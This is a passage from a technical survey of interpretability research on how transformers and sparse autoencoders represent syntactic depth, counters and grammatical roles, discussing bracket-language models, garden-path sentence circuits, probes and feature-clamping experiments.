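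Attention can make this comparison. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that a two-layer transformer can generate bracket strings this way if their depth has a limit. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a simple version. A head in the first layer attends equally to all $t$ symbols so far, counting +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, so its output is the depth divided by $t$. At position 5 that is

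$$\frac{1 + 1 - 1 + 1 - 1}{5} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

The feedforward step converts the result into one of several perpendicular vectors, one for each depth. A head in the second layer then finds the latest opening bracket with the same depth as the current symbol. The depths are equal rather than one apart because the model is predicting a closing bracket that isn't in the input yet. After position 5, the depth is 1. The latest opening bracket at that depth is the round one at position 1, so the next closing bracket must be round.

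A model built like this would suit an SAE well, since each depth has its own direction. It would need few directions for English, because clauses rarely nest more than three deep, as Yao and colleagues note. Sentences have no brackets to mark where phrases end, so the nearest equivalent of a closing bracket would be a feature active at the end of a clause.

### Where depth leaves attachment open

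In "gave children old books", "gave" is the root, "children" and "books" depend on it, and "old" depends on "books", so the depths are 0, 1, 2, 1. If "old" depended on "children" instead, as it could in the many languages that put adjectives after the noun, the depths would be the same. A feature for depth would therefore have the same value at every token under both trees.

Depth says only that the head word is one link closer to the root, and here the words on both sides of "old" fit that description. Closing brackets avoid the problem because their partners are always on the left. If no links cross, one extra bit per word, for the side on which the head word lies, would resolve it. Every word between a head word and its dependent then descends from the head word and is deeper than it. The head word is therefore the nearest word on that side whose depth is one lower. (Head-offset labels,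 described earlier, give the side and the distance together and need no depths.)

Depth distinguishes the readings of the painter sentence, "She painted the lid of the box with a crack". "Lid" is at depth 1 and "box" at depth 3, so "crack" is at depth 3 if the lid has the crack and at depth 5 if the box has it. In the carpenter sentences, "saw" is at depth 2 and "notch" at depth 3. A feature for depth could separate these readings whatever the nouns were. But depth 3 means high attachment for "crack" and low attachment for "notch", so finding the head word also requires the depths of the earlier words.

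### SAEs on three small languages

Menon and colleagues tested whether SAEs learn features for depth and similar counts. Besides the English fragment mentioned earlier, they used two formal languages:

- Dyck-2 contains all balanced strings with two types of bracket.
- Expr contains arithmetic expressions that put each operator before its operands. The operands are single digits or further expressions, and an operator takes one, two or three of them.
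- The English fragment has subjects, verbs and objects, with ten words for each of six parts of speech. It has no prepositions or relative clauses, so it can't test the attachments in the carpenter and painter sentences.

For each language, they trained a two-block transformer with 128-dimensional activation vectors. Each block had an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Over 99% of the strings the models generated were valid. They then trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 features on the output of the first block, some with a sparsity penalty and others with TopK. Each type came in four versions that normalised the data differently.

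Menon and colleagues inspected the features by hand, proposed an explanation for each, and measured how well the explanation correlated with the feature's activity. These are some of the features they found:

| Language | When the feature is active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | Depth is 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Dyck-2 | No bracket of the first type is open | 0.925 |
| Dyck-2 | No bracket of the second type is open | 0.814 |
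| Expr | Exactly one more expression is needed | 0.972 |
| English | The word is an adjective | 0.985 |
| English | The word is a verb | 0.964 |

The feature for depth 11 or more came from data with a mean depth of 8.3. It distinguishes deeply nested brackets from the rest, but matching brackets requires their exact depths, which the feature doesn't indicate.

Another Dyck-2 feature comes closer to expressing a relation. Its values fall into a few narrow ranges, and its value at an opening bracket determines its value at the matching closing bracket. Menon and colleagues found such features mostly at low depths. But with so few ranges, different pairs must often share values. In ( [ ] [ ] ), the two inner pairs are at the same depth. If they had the same values, the feature wouldn't show which closing bracket matched which opening one, and one would again have to look for the most recent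 candidate.

The Expr feature tracks a counter similar to depth. The counter starts at 1, because the model has one expression to write. A digit lowers it by 1, and an operator with $n$ operands raises it by $n - 1$. For + 3 × 4 5, the counts after each symbol are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the feature would be active at "3" and "4", where the count is 1. Menon and colleagues argue that the model must maintain a counter like this, since finding these tokens without one would take a much more complicated procedure.

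A feature for "exactly one" is only slightly more precise than a feature for "11 or more". The count can't go below 1 until the expression is complete, so a feature that was active whenever the count was below 2 would differ from the "exactly one" feature only at the final symbol.

### Clamping the features

Menon and colleagues then clamped the Expr feature while the model completed unfinished expressions. The four examples needed one, two, four and eight more expressions. If the model relied on the feature, setting it to its maximum should have made the model stop after one. The model wrote the required number every time, whether the feature was set to its maximum, zero or minus the maximum. In English, clamping features for other parts of speech had as little effect as clamping the one for adjectives. Menon and colleagues report no clamping results for Dyck-2, so it is unknown whether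 its depth and bracket-matching features affect the output.

Many of these SAEs had already degraded the model's output, so a null result from them would mean little. The table shows the percentage of valid strings when the model ran on the SAE's reconstructions. Each range covers the four normalisation methods, after averaging over SAE sizes and sparsity settings.

| Language | Sparsity penalty | TopK | TopK without normalisation |
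|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 0–0.01% | 0.06–50.02% | 49.27% |
| Expr | 0.06–33.31% | 0–99.88% | 99.88% |
| English | 0.01–1.13% | 0.37–92.46% | 92.46% |

But poor reconstruction does not explain the null results well. Menon and colleagues looked for features only in SAEs that reconstructed well, and the counter and part-of-speech features came from TopK SAEs without normalisation. On Expr, these SAEs preserved almost all of the model's performance. The argument is weaker for Dyck-2, where even these SAEs lost about half of the valid strings on average.

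The SAEs with the Dyck-2 and English features listed above also allowed 128 active features per token, as many as the activation vector has entries, so their codes were hardly sparse. The Expr SAE allowed 16.

Redundancy is a better explanation. During clamping, the reconstruction replaces the whole output of the first block, so the second block receives no other information. If the model still writes four expressions when the feature indicates one, the correct count must come from other features. They may represent the count itself, or the second block may recompute it from features at earlier tokens. The null result therefore shows that this one feature doesn't control the count, but the dictionary may still represent the count and the model may still use it. A stronger test would clamp all the features that vary with the count, each to a value typical of the new count.

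In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what changes the output, without using SAEs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. In the main model, a probe's predictions of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Yet on the harder versions of the task, removing the probe's direction from the activation vectors didn't reduce accuracy. Accuracy depended instead on the attention from a position to the opening bracket that had to be closed next. Blocking that single link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

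Depth may still matter to the matching despite these results. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed their probes' directions from the query and key vectors, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results probably differ because the probes used vectors from the final block, after the attention step that matches the brackets, when depth may no longer have mattered.

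Much the same pattern appeared when models had to make a verb agree with its subject across up to three prepositional phrases. Blocking the link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models. The fourth used attention in both layers, and blocking the link in both also reduced its accuracy to chance.

### Training features to have effects

Menon and colleagues also changed the training so that features would affect the output. The new loss term pairs each token with the token in the same sequence whose feature values are closest to its own. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ be the two lists of feature values, and let $g$ be the rest of the model, which turns such a list into scores for the next token. With a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the added term is the squared difference

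$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} = \big\lVert g\big(\lambda \mathbf{f}_1 + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{f}_2\big) - \big(\lambda\, g(\mathbf{f}_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(\mathbf{f}_2)\big) \big\rVert^2.$$

The loss is small if mixing the features of two tokens has the same effect as mixing their predictions. Training uses pairs of tokens, but each feature depends on only one activation vector.

In the English fragment, only a noun can follow an adjective, and raising a single adjective feature was enough to make nouns more common. Raising the verb features made verbs rarer, since a verb can't follow another verb. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of words changed noticeably.

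The method found no interpretable features in Dyck-2 or Expr. Menon and colleagues trace this to the loss, which is lowest when $g$ is linear. A feedforward layer is closer to linear than an attention layer, so training favours features that act through the feedforward layer. To check this, they clamped the adjective feature and passed on only the resulting change in the feedforward output. The predictions were almost the same as with the full change. Passing on only the change in the attention output barely changed the predictions from those without clamping.

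The training produced new features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs but none for nouns, which is a serious limitation for syntax. The part of speech alone determines what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, which the model has to infer from other words. The training therefore produced features with causal effects for word categories, but not for the roles and counts that matter most for attachment.

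### How a dictionary divides a count

A model could store depth as a position along a straight line or a curve, or give each depth a separate direction. A curve or separate directions make it easier for attention to select a particular depth. Suppose a head needs to attend to the bracket at depth 2 among brackets at depths 1, 2 and 3. If each depth is just a number, multiplying each by 2 gives scores of 2, 4 and 6, so the bracket at depth 3 scores highest. With perpendicular unit vectors, the scores are 0, 1 and 0. A straight line is enough if the model needs only a threshold, such as "nested or not".

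As noted earlier, a feature with an ordinary ReLU can't be active only in the middle of a straight line. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that TopK SAEs are more flexible because they keep only the $k$ largest feature values. For example, suppose $k = 1$ and three features have the values $4 - x$, $2.5$ and $x$ at depth $x$. The first is active at depth 1, the second at depth 2 and the third at depth 3. So a TopK feature that is active only at middle depths doesn't prove that the model represents depth along a curve.

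*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how a commercial model keeps a count. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, which requires counting the characters since the last line break. In a dictionary of 10 million features, the researchers found ten that track this count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative values show where the count lies between them.

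These features approximate a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance between them. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a successful linear probe doesn't show that a model stores a count along a straight line.

To test whether the model uses the curve, they replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

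$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_c$$

Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter where the model broke the line. This result is strong evidence that the model uses the count, but the evidence applies to the whole curve rather than to any one of the ten features.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses the count much as the bracket models use depth, in that each token holds a number and attention computes the relation. Features at each line break record the width of the line, and some attention heads compare that width with the current count. These heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, and they attend to the line break when the line is nearly full.

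Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a general account of how SAEs represent such curves, which they call manifolds. A few features could span all the dimensions the curve occupies, with all of them active at every point. Alternatively, many features could each cover a piece of the curve. They call this tiling, and distinguish shattering, where the pieces barely overlap, from dilution, where many redundant features overlap.

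In Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had features for a particular last digit, which were active every ten years, alongside features for the decade. In artificial data, SAEs recovered the curves best with about four active features per example, shattered them with fewer and diluted them with more.

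A dictionary could divide depth in the same way, with overlapping features for depths 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on. Changing a token's depth from 2 to 5 would then require lowering some features and raising others. Bhalla and colleagues argue that changing one such feature pushes the vector off the curve, to a point that matches no value of the count. When they instead moved vectors between the averages for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly. Their argument could help explain why clamping the Expr counter had no effect.

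Designing a dictionary around groups of features might help, since one group could represent a whole curve. But *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that making a group large enough to hold a concept doesn't ensure that training will gather the concept into it.

### Depth in larger models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced a depth counter through an OpenAI model trained on Python code. They had forced most of the model's weights to zero so that each unit had few connections, which made an SAE unnecessary. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was nested.

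One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a single entry of the activation vector. The size of that entry represents the nesting depth. A later head predicts two closing brackets only if the entry exceeds a threshold.

Gao and colleagues used this account to predict mistakes. Because the head takes an average, two opening brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, while one among five gives 0.2, so a long nested list can look shallower than a short flat one. When they lengthened nested lists, the model wrongly wrote only one closing bracket, as predicted, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list twice. These results are good causal evidence that the model encodes depth and applies a threshold to it, but the model is small, and the results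 don't show that it pairs brackets.

None of this work demonstrates a feature for bracket depth in a production-scale model. The closest finding is a set of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the row and column of a table, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in an appendix, but a position in a table isn't a level of nesting. They plot the features' activity on 20 artificial tables and report no interventions, so the evidence is only descriptive.

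Current dictionaries may contain depth features that no one has recognised. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by testing them on artificial text with known line widths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats their study on open models, identifies cases where automatically written descriptions of such features are wrong. A feature for depth 3 could likewise be labelled "closing bracket" until someone tested it on text with known depths.

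## Features that separate the readings of ambiguous sentences

The most direct evidence about attachment features in ordinary English comes from garden-path sentences. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for SAE features that affect whether a model treats a noun as the object of the verb before it. They found features for grammatical roles, and clamping these features changed how the model continued the sentence. Their sentences can't show whether any feature identifies a head word, though, because the ambiguity is never between two head words that are both already in the text.

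### Object or subject

Two of the sentence beginnings they studied are:

- After the politician signed the bill
- The guitarist knew the song

In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" could be the object of "signed", in which case a comma could come next. It could also be the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was all over the news." Likewise, in "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" could be what the guitarist knew, or it could start a new clause, as in "The guitarist knew the song was too long."

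The full set had 72 sentences, 24 of each of three types. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) gives an example of the third type: "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", meaning that the girl who was fed the lamb remained calm. People slow down most on this type, less on sentences like the politician one, and least on those like the guitarist one. Hanna and Mueller left the third type out of their main feature analysis because Pythia gave little probability to either continuation they measured, so the results below come from the two easier types.

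They tested Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters and six layers, and the larger Gemma-2-2b. To measure which reading a model favored, they compared the probability of a comma (for the politician type) or a full stop (for the guitarist type) with the probability of "was". Both models favored the object reading of the politician sentences and the subject reading of the guitarist sentences. When a different verb removed the ambiguity, the probabilities shifted as expected. "Rejected" needs an object, so it made the comma more likely, while "arrived" can't take one, so it made "was" more likely.

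### Scoring features by their effect

Hanna and Mueller then estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference $m$ between the two probabilities. The exact contribution is the change in $m$ when the feature's value $f_i$ drops to zero, but measuring that takes a separate run of the model for every feature. They approximated it by multiplying the value by an average slope:

$$\widehat{E}_i = f_i \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{K}f_i}$$

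The slope is the rate at which $m$ changes with the feature's value. They took it at evenly spaced points between zero and $f_i$, with $K = 10$, because a single slope can be misleading when the effect isn't linear. They kept the features whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. These features and the causal links between them are called a circuit.

To check how much of the model's behaviour a circuit explains, they measured its faithfulness:

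$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}\right]$$

In this formula, $m$ is the difference between the scores that the model converts into probabilities. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit's features switched on, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all features off. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference.

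| Model | Sentence type | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | Politician | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | Guitarist | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Politician | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Guitarist | 179 | 0.07 |

All four values are far from 1. A value of 0.20 means the circuit recovers only a fifth of the effect. A value of 3.48 also means important features are missing. Suppose features favouring the subject reading add 10 to the difference and features favouring the object reading subtract 8, leaving 2. A circuit whose features add 8 and subtract only 1 would give 7, or 3.5 times the full model's value. Hanna and Mueller think Pythia's politician circuit similarly lacks many features that favour the object reading.

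Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The labelled features are therefore some of the strongest parts of a mechanism that is still mostly undescribed.

### What the features mark

Most of the features in Pythia's circuits are in the embeddings and the first layers, and each is active on one particular word. One is active only on "the", although "the" is equally compatible with both readings. Some features had no pattern that the researchers could recognise. In the later layers, however, they found features that match grammatical descriptions:

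| When the feature is active | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The word could end a subordinate clause | Object, when active on "bill" |
| The noun is the subject of a clause that completes a verb such as "knew" | Subject |
| The noun is an object or follows a preposition | Object |

Hanna and Mueller assigned these descriptions by reading the passages where each feature was most active. They didn't rely on automatic labelling because it tended to describe vocabulary or meaning and miss syntactic patterns.

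The end-of-clause feature could also be described more simply, as a feature that predicts a comma. It is active wherever the clause could end given the words so far, which is where a comma is likely, and the method selects features for their effect on the next token. The feature for objects and nouns after prepositions is harder to explain this way, because many different tokens can follow such nouns.

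### Clamping groups of features

To test whether the model uses these features, Hanna and Mueller clamped them in groups. In the politician sentences, they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to zero on "bill". They also set the end-of-clause features to 2.0 on "signed" and to zero on "bill", as if the clause had ended at the verb. Pythia then preferred "was" to the comma. In the guitarist sentences, they turned the object features on and the subject features off. They also turned off the features for verbs that introduce a clause, and Pythia then preferred the full stop to "was". Clamping the same number of random features had no visible effect.

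The same clamping reversed Pythia's preferences in a larger benchmark of 7,952 politician-type and 7,948 guitarist-type sentences, so the effect isn't limited to the few sentences used to find the features. The result is also much clearer than the one Menon and colleagues obtained by clamping single features in their small models. Changing several related features at several words may explain the difference, but it also means that the result can't be attributed to any single feature.

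The values may not be realistic, since the average activations of the features for each reading were between 0.27 and 0.41 on the ambiguous sentences, well below 2.0. In Gemma, clamping reversed the preference in the politician sentences. In the guitarist sentences, it raised the probability of a full stop from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-3}$ and lowered that of "was" to $10^{-9}$. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but nearly all the probability was on other tokens, which looks more like a disrupted sentence than a clean switch to the object reading.

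### Both readings at once

In both types of ambiguous sentence, features for the two readings were active together, with more than half of the features for each reading above zero. Since SAE features are inactive on most text, Hanna and Mueller conclude that Pythia represents both readings instead of only one.

This is what one would expect from a left-to-right model. At "bill", it has to assign probabilities to both the comma and "was". But features for two readings aren't the same as two parse trees. The parser that Zhou and colleagues built does represent alternative trees. It gives every possible link $e$ a score $\phi(e)$, and the probability of a tree $t$ is

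$$p(t) = \frac{\prod_{e \in t}\phi(e)}{\sum_{t'}\prod_{e \in t'}\phi(e)}.$$

Each tree is a complete set of compatible links. If "bill" is the object of "signed" in one tree, it can't also be the subject of the next verb in that tree. A list of active features lacks this grouping, so if features for "object", "subject" and "end of clause" are all active, the list doesn't show which of them belong to the same reading. Hanna and Mueller caution that representing both readings doesn't mean the model treats them as mutually exclusive.

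### A probe that takes two tokens

The same paper also used a probe that comes closer to attachment as a grammarian would define it. The probe is a small neural network that takes the activation vectors of two words, $\mathbf{h}_1$ and $\mathbf{h}_2$. Its output is a probability for each of three actions $a$ that a parser could take:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{e}_a \cdot \mathrm{MLP}([\mathbf{h}_1, \mathbf{h}_2]) + b_a\right)$$

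The probe's three possible actions are to make the first word depend on the second, make the second depend on the first, or leave the two unlinked. Hanna and Mueller trained the probe on parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank, then applied it to the verb and final noun in the beginnings of their garden-path sentences.

The probe gave a higher probability to a link that made "bill" a dependent of "signed" in the politician sentences, and to no link in the guitarist sentences. It gave both options moderate probability in every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. These results agree with the feature analysis. The probe was less reliable on the unambiguous sentences with verbs like "arrived", perhaps because such sentences normally have a comma after the verb.

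The probe also relies on many of the circuit's features. Hanna and Mueller scored SAE features by their effect on the probe's output, then selected the top features in each layer, matching the number in the circuit. These included 60–80% of the circuit's features in the embeddings and 35–45% in the two layers with the clearest syntactic features. Randomly chosen features would have had almost no overlap with the circuit.

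Role features help the probe detect whether two words are linked, but the researcher chooses which two words to test. The probe could in principle pick out "signed" as the head of "bill" if it were applied to "bill" and each earlier word. But the object feature has only one value at "bill", and that value doesn't show which earlier word is the head.

The probe also doesn't show that the model itself computes the link. According to *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), how well probes recover syntax from a model doesn't explain how well the model does on syntactic tests, such as choosing between "aggravate" and "aggravates" to match a subject.

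### A role, but not a head word

These features clearly reach the second of the four grades of expressing attachment described earlier. They are role features rather than mere correlates of a reading, because they are active on many different nouns in ordinary text and clamping them affects the choice between readings.

To reach the next grade, they would have to identify the head word. Consider a sentence with two verbs that take objects:

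- After the politician who wrote the speech signed the bill, the reporters left.

"Speech" is the object of "wrote" and "bill" is the object of "signed", so an ideal object feature would be active on both nouns. To find which verb a noun attaches to, one has to combine the feature with the rest of the sentence, for example by choosing the nearest verb to the left.

That rule works for most English objects, so a role feature plus the sentence is often enough. In this way the features resemble the four-bit labels described earlier, although nobody has tried to rebuild trees from an SAE's role features.

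Garden-path sentences of these types also can't test for anything more than a single yes/no feature. Under the object reading, the head of "bill" is "signed". Under the subject reading, the head is a verb that hasn't appeared yet, so no feature at "bill" could point to it. The model only has to represent whether the noun attaches to the verb before it.

Roles can't separate the readings when both candidates have the same role. In the painter sentence, Pythia's feature for objects and nouns after prepositions should be active on "lid", "box" and "crack", whether the lid or the box has the crack. In the carpenter sentences, it should be active on both "saw" and "notch". A choice between two verbs raises the same problem, as in "The guitarist said the singer left on Monday".

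### After the ambiguity is resolved

Hanna and Mueller also tested whether a model uses the same features to answer questions about a sentence it has finished reading. For a sentence like "After the politician signed the bill was all over the news", the question might be whether the politician signed the bill. Pythia performed at chance, while Gemma answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for the guitarist type and 70.9% for the politician type.

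The features that mattered for Gemma's answers were almost entirely different from those in the earlier circuits. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either circuit, was 0% for the guitarist type and 0.2% for the politician type. Switching off the ten strongest features for either reading changed accuracy on the same type of sentence by at most two percentage points. The features with the largest effects on the answers simply favoured "Yes" or "No", and some were active on phrases such as "Of course".

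It would be easy to conclude that the role features stop mattering once the sentence is over. More recent work on activation vectors suggests otherwise. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave 24 models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Each was followed by an unrelated beginning, such as "While the nurse washed". Ding measured how strongly the models then preferred an object reading:

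$$L = \log P(\text{washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{washed, the baby})$$

The garden-path sentence raised this preference even though "the deer" had turned out not to be an object. In the main comparison, which covered 22 of the models, the effect was 76% as large as for a sentence in which the noun was the object.

Because of the mask, the vectors at "the deer" don't change when the model reaches "ran", and later tokens can still attend to them. When Ding replaced those vectors in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, almost all the effect disappeared. Further tests traced it to information about the noun's role. So a role recorded at one token can influence the structure of later text, even if it has little effect on answers to questions. Ding didn't use SAEs, so it isn't known whether features like those in Pythia produce this effect.

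*Priors in Time* (2025) applied SAEs to garden-path sentences and found that the similarity between the features of different words changed sharply when an unambiguous word replaced the misleading one.

### Do the features track words?

A sceptic could argue that these features respond to vocabulary and only appear to mark roles. Some nouns are usually objects, and some verbs nearly always take an object. The subject feature might be active on nouns that often follow "knew that", and the object feature on nouns that often follow "signed".

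Existing dictionaries give this explanation some support. *Tokenized SAEs* estimates that 35–45% of the features in a GPT-2 dictionary mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. It also finds that the last three tokens alone usually produce a vector close to the one produced by the full text. In the politician sentence, those tokens are "signed the bill", which suggest an object. A feature that responded to many such three-word sequences would look like an object feature.

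*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests directly for this kind of mistake. The researchers took features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary passages. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the features responded. For each of 248 remaining features, another language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

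The paper also explains why the sparsity penalty could favour words. Suppose reasoning always adds a fixed cue of size 1 along one direction, such as the direction for "wait", and a variable part spread over 100 other directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. For perpendicular directions and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the best sparse code shrinks every value by 0.2 and sets any value smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a value of 0.8, while about 95% of the other values become zero. This argument applies to syntax only if a model stores structure spread out in a similar way. A reusable direction for "object" would be a fixed cue, so an SAE should keep it.

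Clamping doesn't rule out the sceptic's explanation, because features for single words also affect the model's output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, identified features that respond to one vocabulary item and removed them one at a time. In 178 of the 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer they tested, removing these features lowered the model's score for the matching token significantly more than removing comparable features did.

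Still, Pythia's role features don't fit the strictest version of the explanation well, in which each feature tracks one word. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found only 364 single-token features by their main definition, 91% of them in the first layer. Hanna and Mueller similarly found word features mostly in the early layers and role features in the later ones. Pythia's role features could more plausibly be tracking large families of words or short sequences.

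Cho and colleagues also found that a feature's importance depends on how researchers trained the dictionary. With one family of SAEs for Llama models, 96–98% of the tokens kept roughly their previous rank at the same layer after researchers removed their feature, presumably because other features compensated for the loss. With most other SAEs, far fewer tokens did. Hanna and Mueller used one set of SAEs per model, so the same clamping might work less well with a different set.

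### What parts of speech show

Parts of speech are a simpler case of separating grammar from vocabulary. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) studied a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B on a treebank of about 250,000 tokens. Each part of speech, such as noun or verb, corresponded to a group of features rather than a single one, and the groups together contained 498 features. A classifier that used only these 498 was about as accurate as one that used the whole dictionary.

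The groups overlapped heavily. The average score was 0.27, where 1 means a group is active only on its own part of speech and 0.06 is chance. For example, features for adjectives were often active on nouns. Categories with few members, such as determiners, needed fewer features, but Bondielli and colleagues attribute this to the small vocabulary of those categories rather than to a more abstract representation.

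To test whether the classifier relied on word identity, they gave every word a random part of speech and retrained it. Its accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.88 for the real labels, and they conclude that word identity plays only a minor role. But a baseline classifier trained on the model's initial word vectors, before any context enters, also reached 0.88, which weakens this conclusion. Similar words have similar vectors and usually the same part of speech, so a classifier can do well on real labels and badly on random ones without using context. The random-label test therefore shows that the classifier didn't just memorise a list of words, but not that the features represent a word's role in a particular sentence.

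There is other evidence that some grammatical features are broader than individual words. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports SAE features for grammatical concepts that work across languages, which a feature tied to one English word couldn't do. But a feature can still be narrower than its label. In related work on subject–verb agreement, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* found that a feature for plural nouns seemed specific to those for people, such as "children".

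### Controls for vocabulary

A role feature should change when a sentence's structure changes but its words don't, and it should stay the same when the words change but the structure doesn't. Making both comparisons would separate structure from vocabulary.

Hanna and Mueller's larger benchmark partly covers new words, since turning the features up or down has the same effect in thousands of other sentences. But the benchmark doesn't show that the features take the right values in those sentences without intervention, and anyone reading a dictionary to find out how a model parsed a sentence relies on those values. Hanna and Mueller's unambiguous versions also differ in both vocabulary and structure, as with "rejected" and "arrived".

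Ding's experiments contain a better design, which could be applied to features. It uses four beginnings that combine two verbs with the presence or absence of a comma. The table shows the values that three imaginary features would have at "deer":

| Beginning | Feature for a recent comma | Feature for "hunted" | Feature for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
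| While the man slept the deer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| While the man hunted, the deer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| While the man slept, the deer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One then subtracts the value for "slept" from the value for "hunted", separately with and without the comma, and compares the two differences. For the object feature, the result is

$$(1 - 0) - (0 - 0) = 1.$$

The difference of differences is $(0 - 0) - (1 - 1) = 0$ for the comma feature and $(1 - 0) - (1 - 0) = 0$ for the "hunted" feature. It can be nonzero only for a feature that depends on the verb and the comma together.

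A feature for the exact sequence "hunted the deer" would also score 1. Ding's design deals with this by adding "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", which contains the same sequence although "the deer" can't be an object. In the typical model, this sentence had 12% of the garden-path sentence's effect on later text, but the figure was 45% in Llama 3.1 70B and more than half in two Qwen models. So the word sequence can influence even a large model when the grammar rules out "the deer" as an object, and it could influence an SAE feature too.

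Ding tested new words under one structure by pairing each sentence only with later beginnings that shared none of its content words. Zhang and McCoy varied the words more systematically, but with only one structure. A convincing test of a role feature would combine a large vocabulary with at least two structures.

### Choosing between two nouns

No published study appears to have tested whether SAE features distinguish which of two nouns a modifier attaches to, as in the painter sentence. Arnold and Gröbner's prompts offer a choice between a verb and a noun. Studies of attachment to one of two nouns have examined models' predictions rather than their features. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* does this for current models. *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment* (2020) found that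 recurrent networks favoured the nearer noun even when the grammar ruled it out. Similarly, a feature that seems to mark low attachment might only mark the most recent noun.

Relative clauses would allow a well-controlled test, because the verb can show which noun they modify:

| Beginning | The clause attaches to |
|---|---|
| She painted the lids of the box that was | box (nearer noun) |
| She painted the lid of the boxes that were | boxes (nearer noun) |
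| She painted the lids of the box that were | lids (farther noun) |
| She painted the lid of the boxes that was | lid (farther noun) |

Every word in the table occurs equally often with each reading, so a feature tied to any single word, such as "was" or "boxes", couldn't separate the readings. A feature for "verb of a relative clause" couldn't either. A feature for attachment to the nearer noun should be active on the last word of the first two beginnings and inactive on the last word of the other two, and the same pattern should hold for jars and covers.

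A clamping test could also use the same sentences one word earlier, at "that", if the model is already biased towards one noun there. Turning up a feature for the nearer noun should make "was" more likely after "the lids of the box that" and "were" more likely after "the lid of the boxes that". A feature that only promotes "was" would make it more likely after both.

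## Attention and dictionaries of feature pairs

Attention assigns a weight to every pair of words in a text. If most of the weight at "crack" goes to "box", one could argue that the link between the two words represents the attachment, rather than a feature at either word. The natural unit for syntax would then be a pair of features, one at the modifier and one at the head word. An ordinary dictionary would describe each feature separately but not their pairing.

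### From a query-key score to feature pairs

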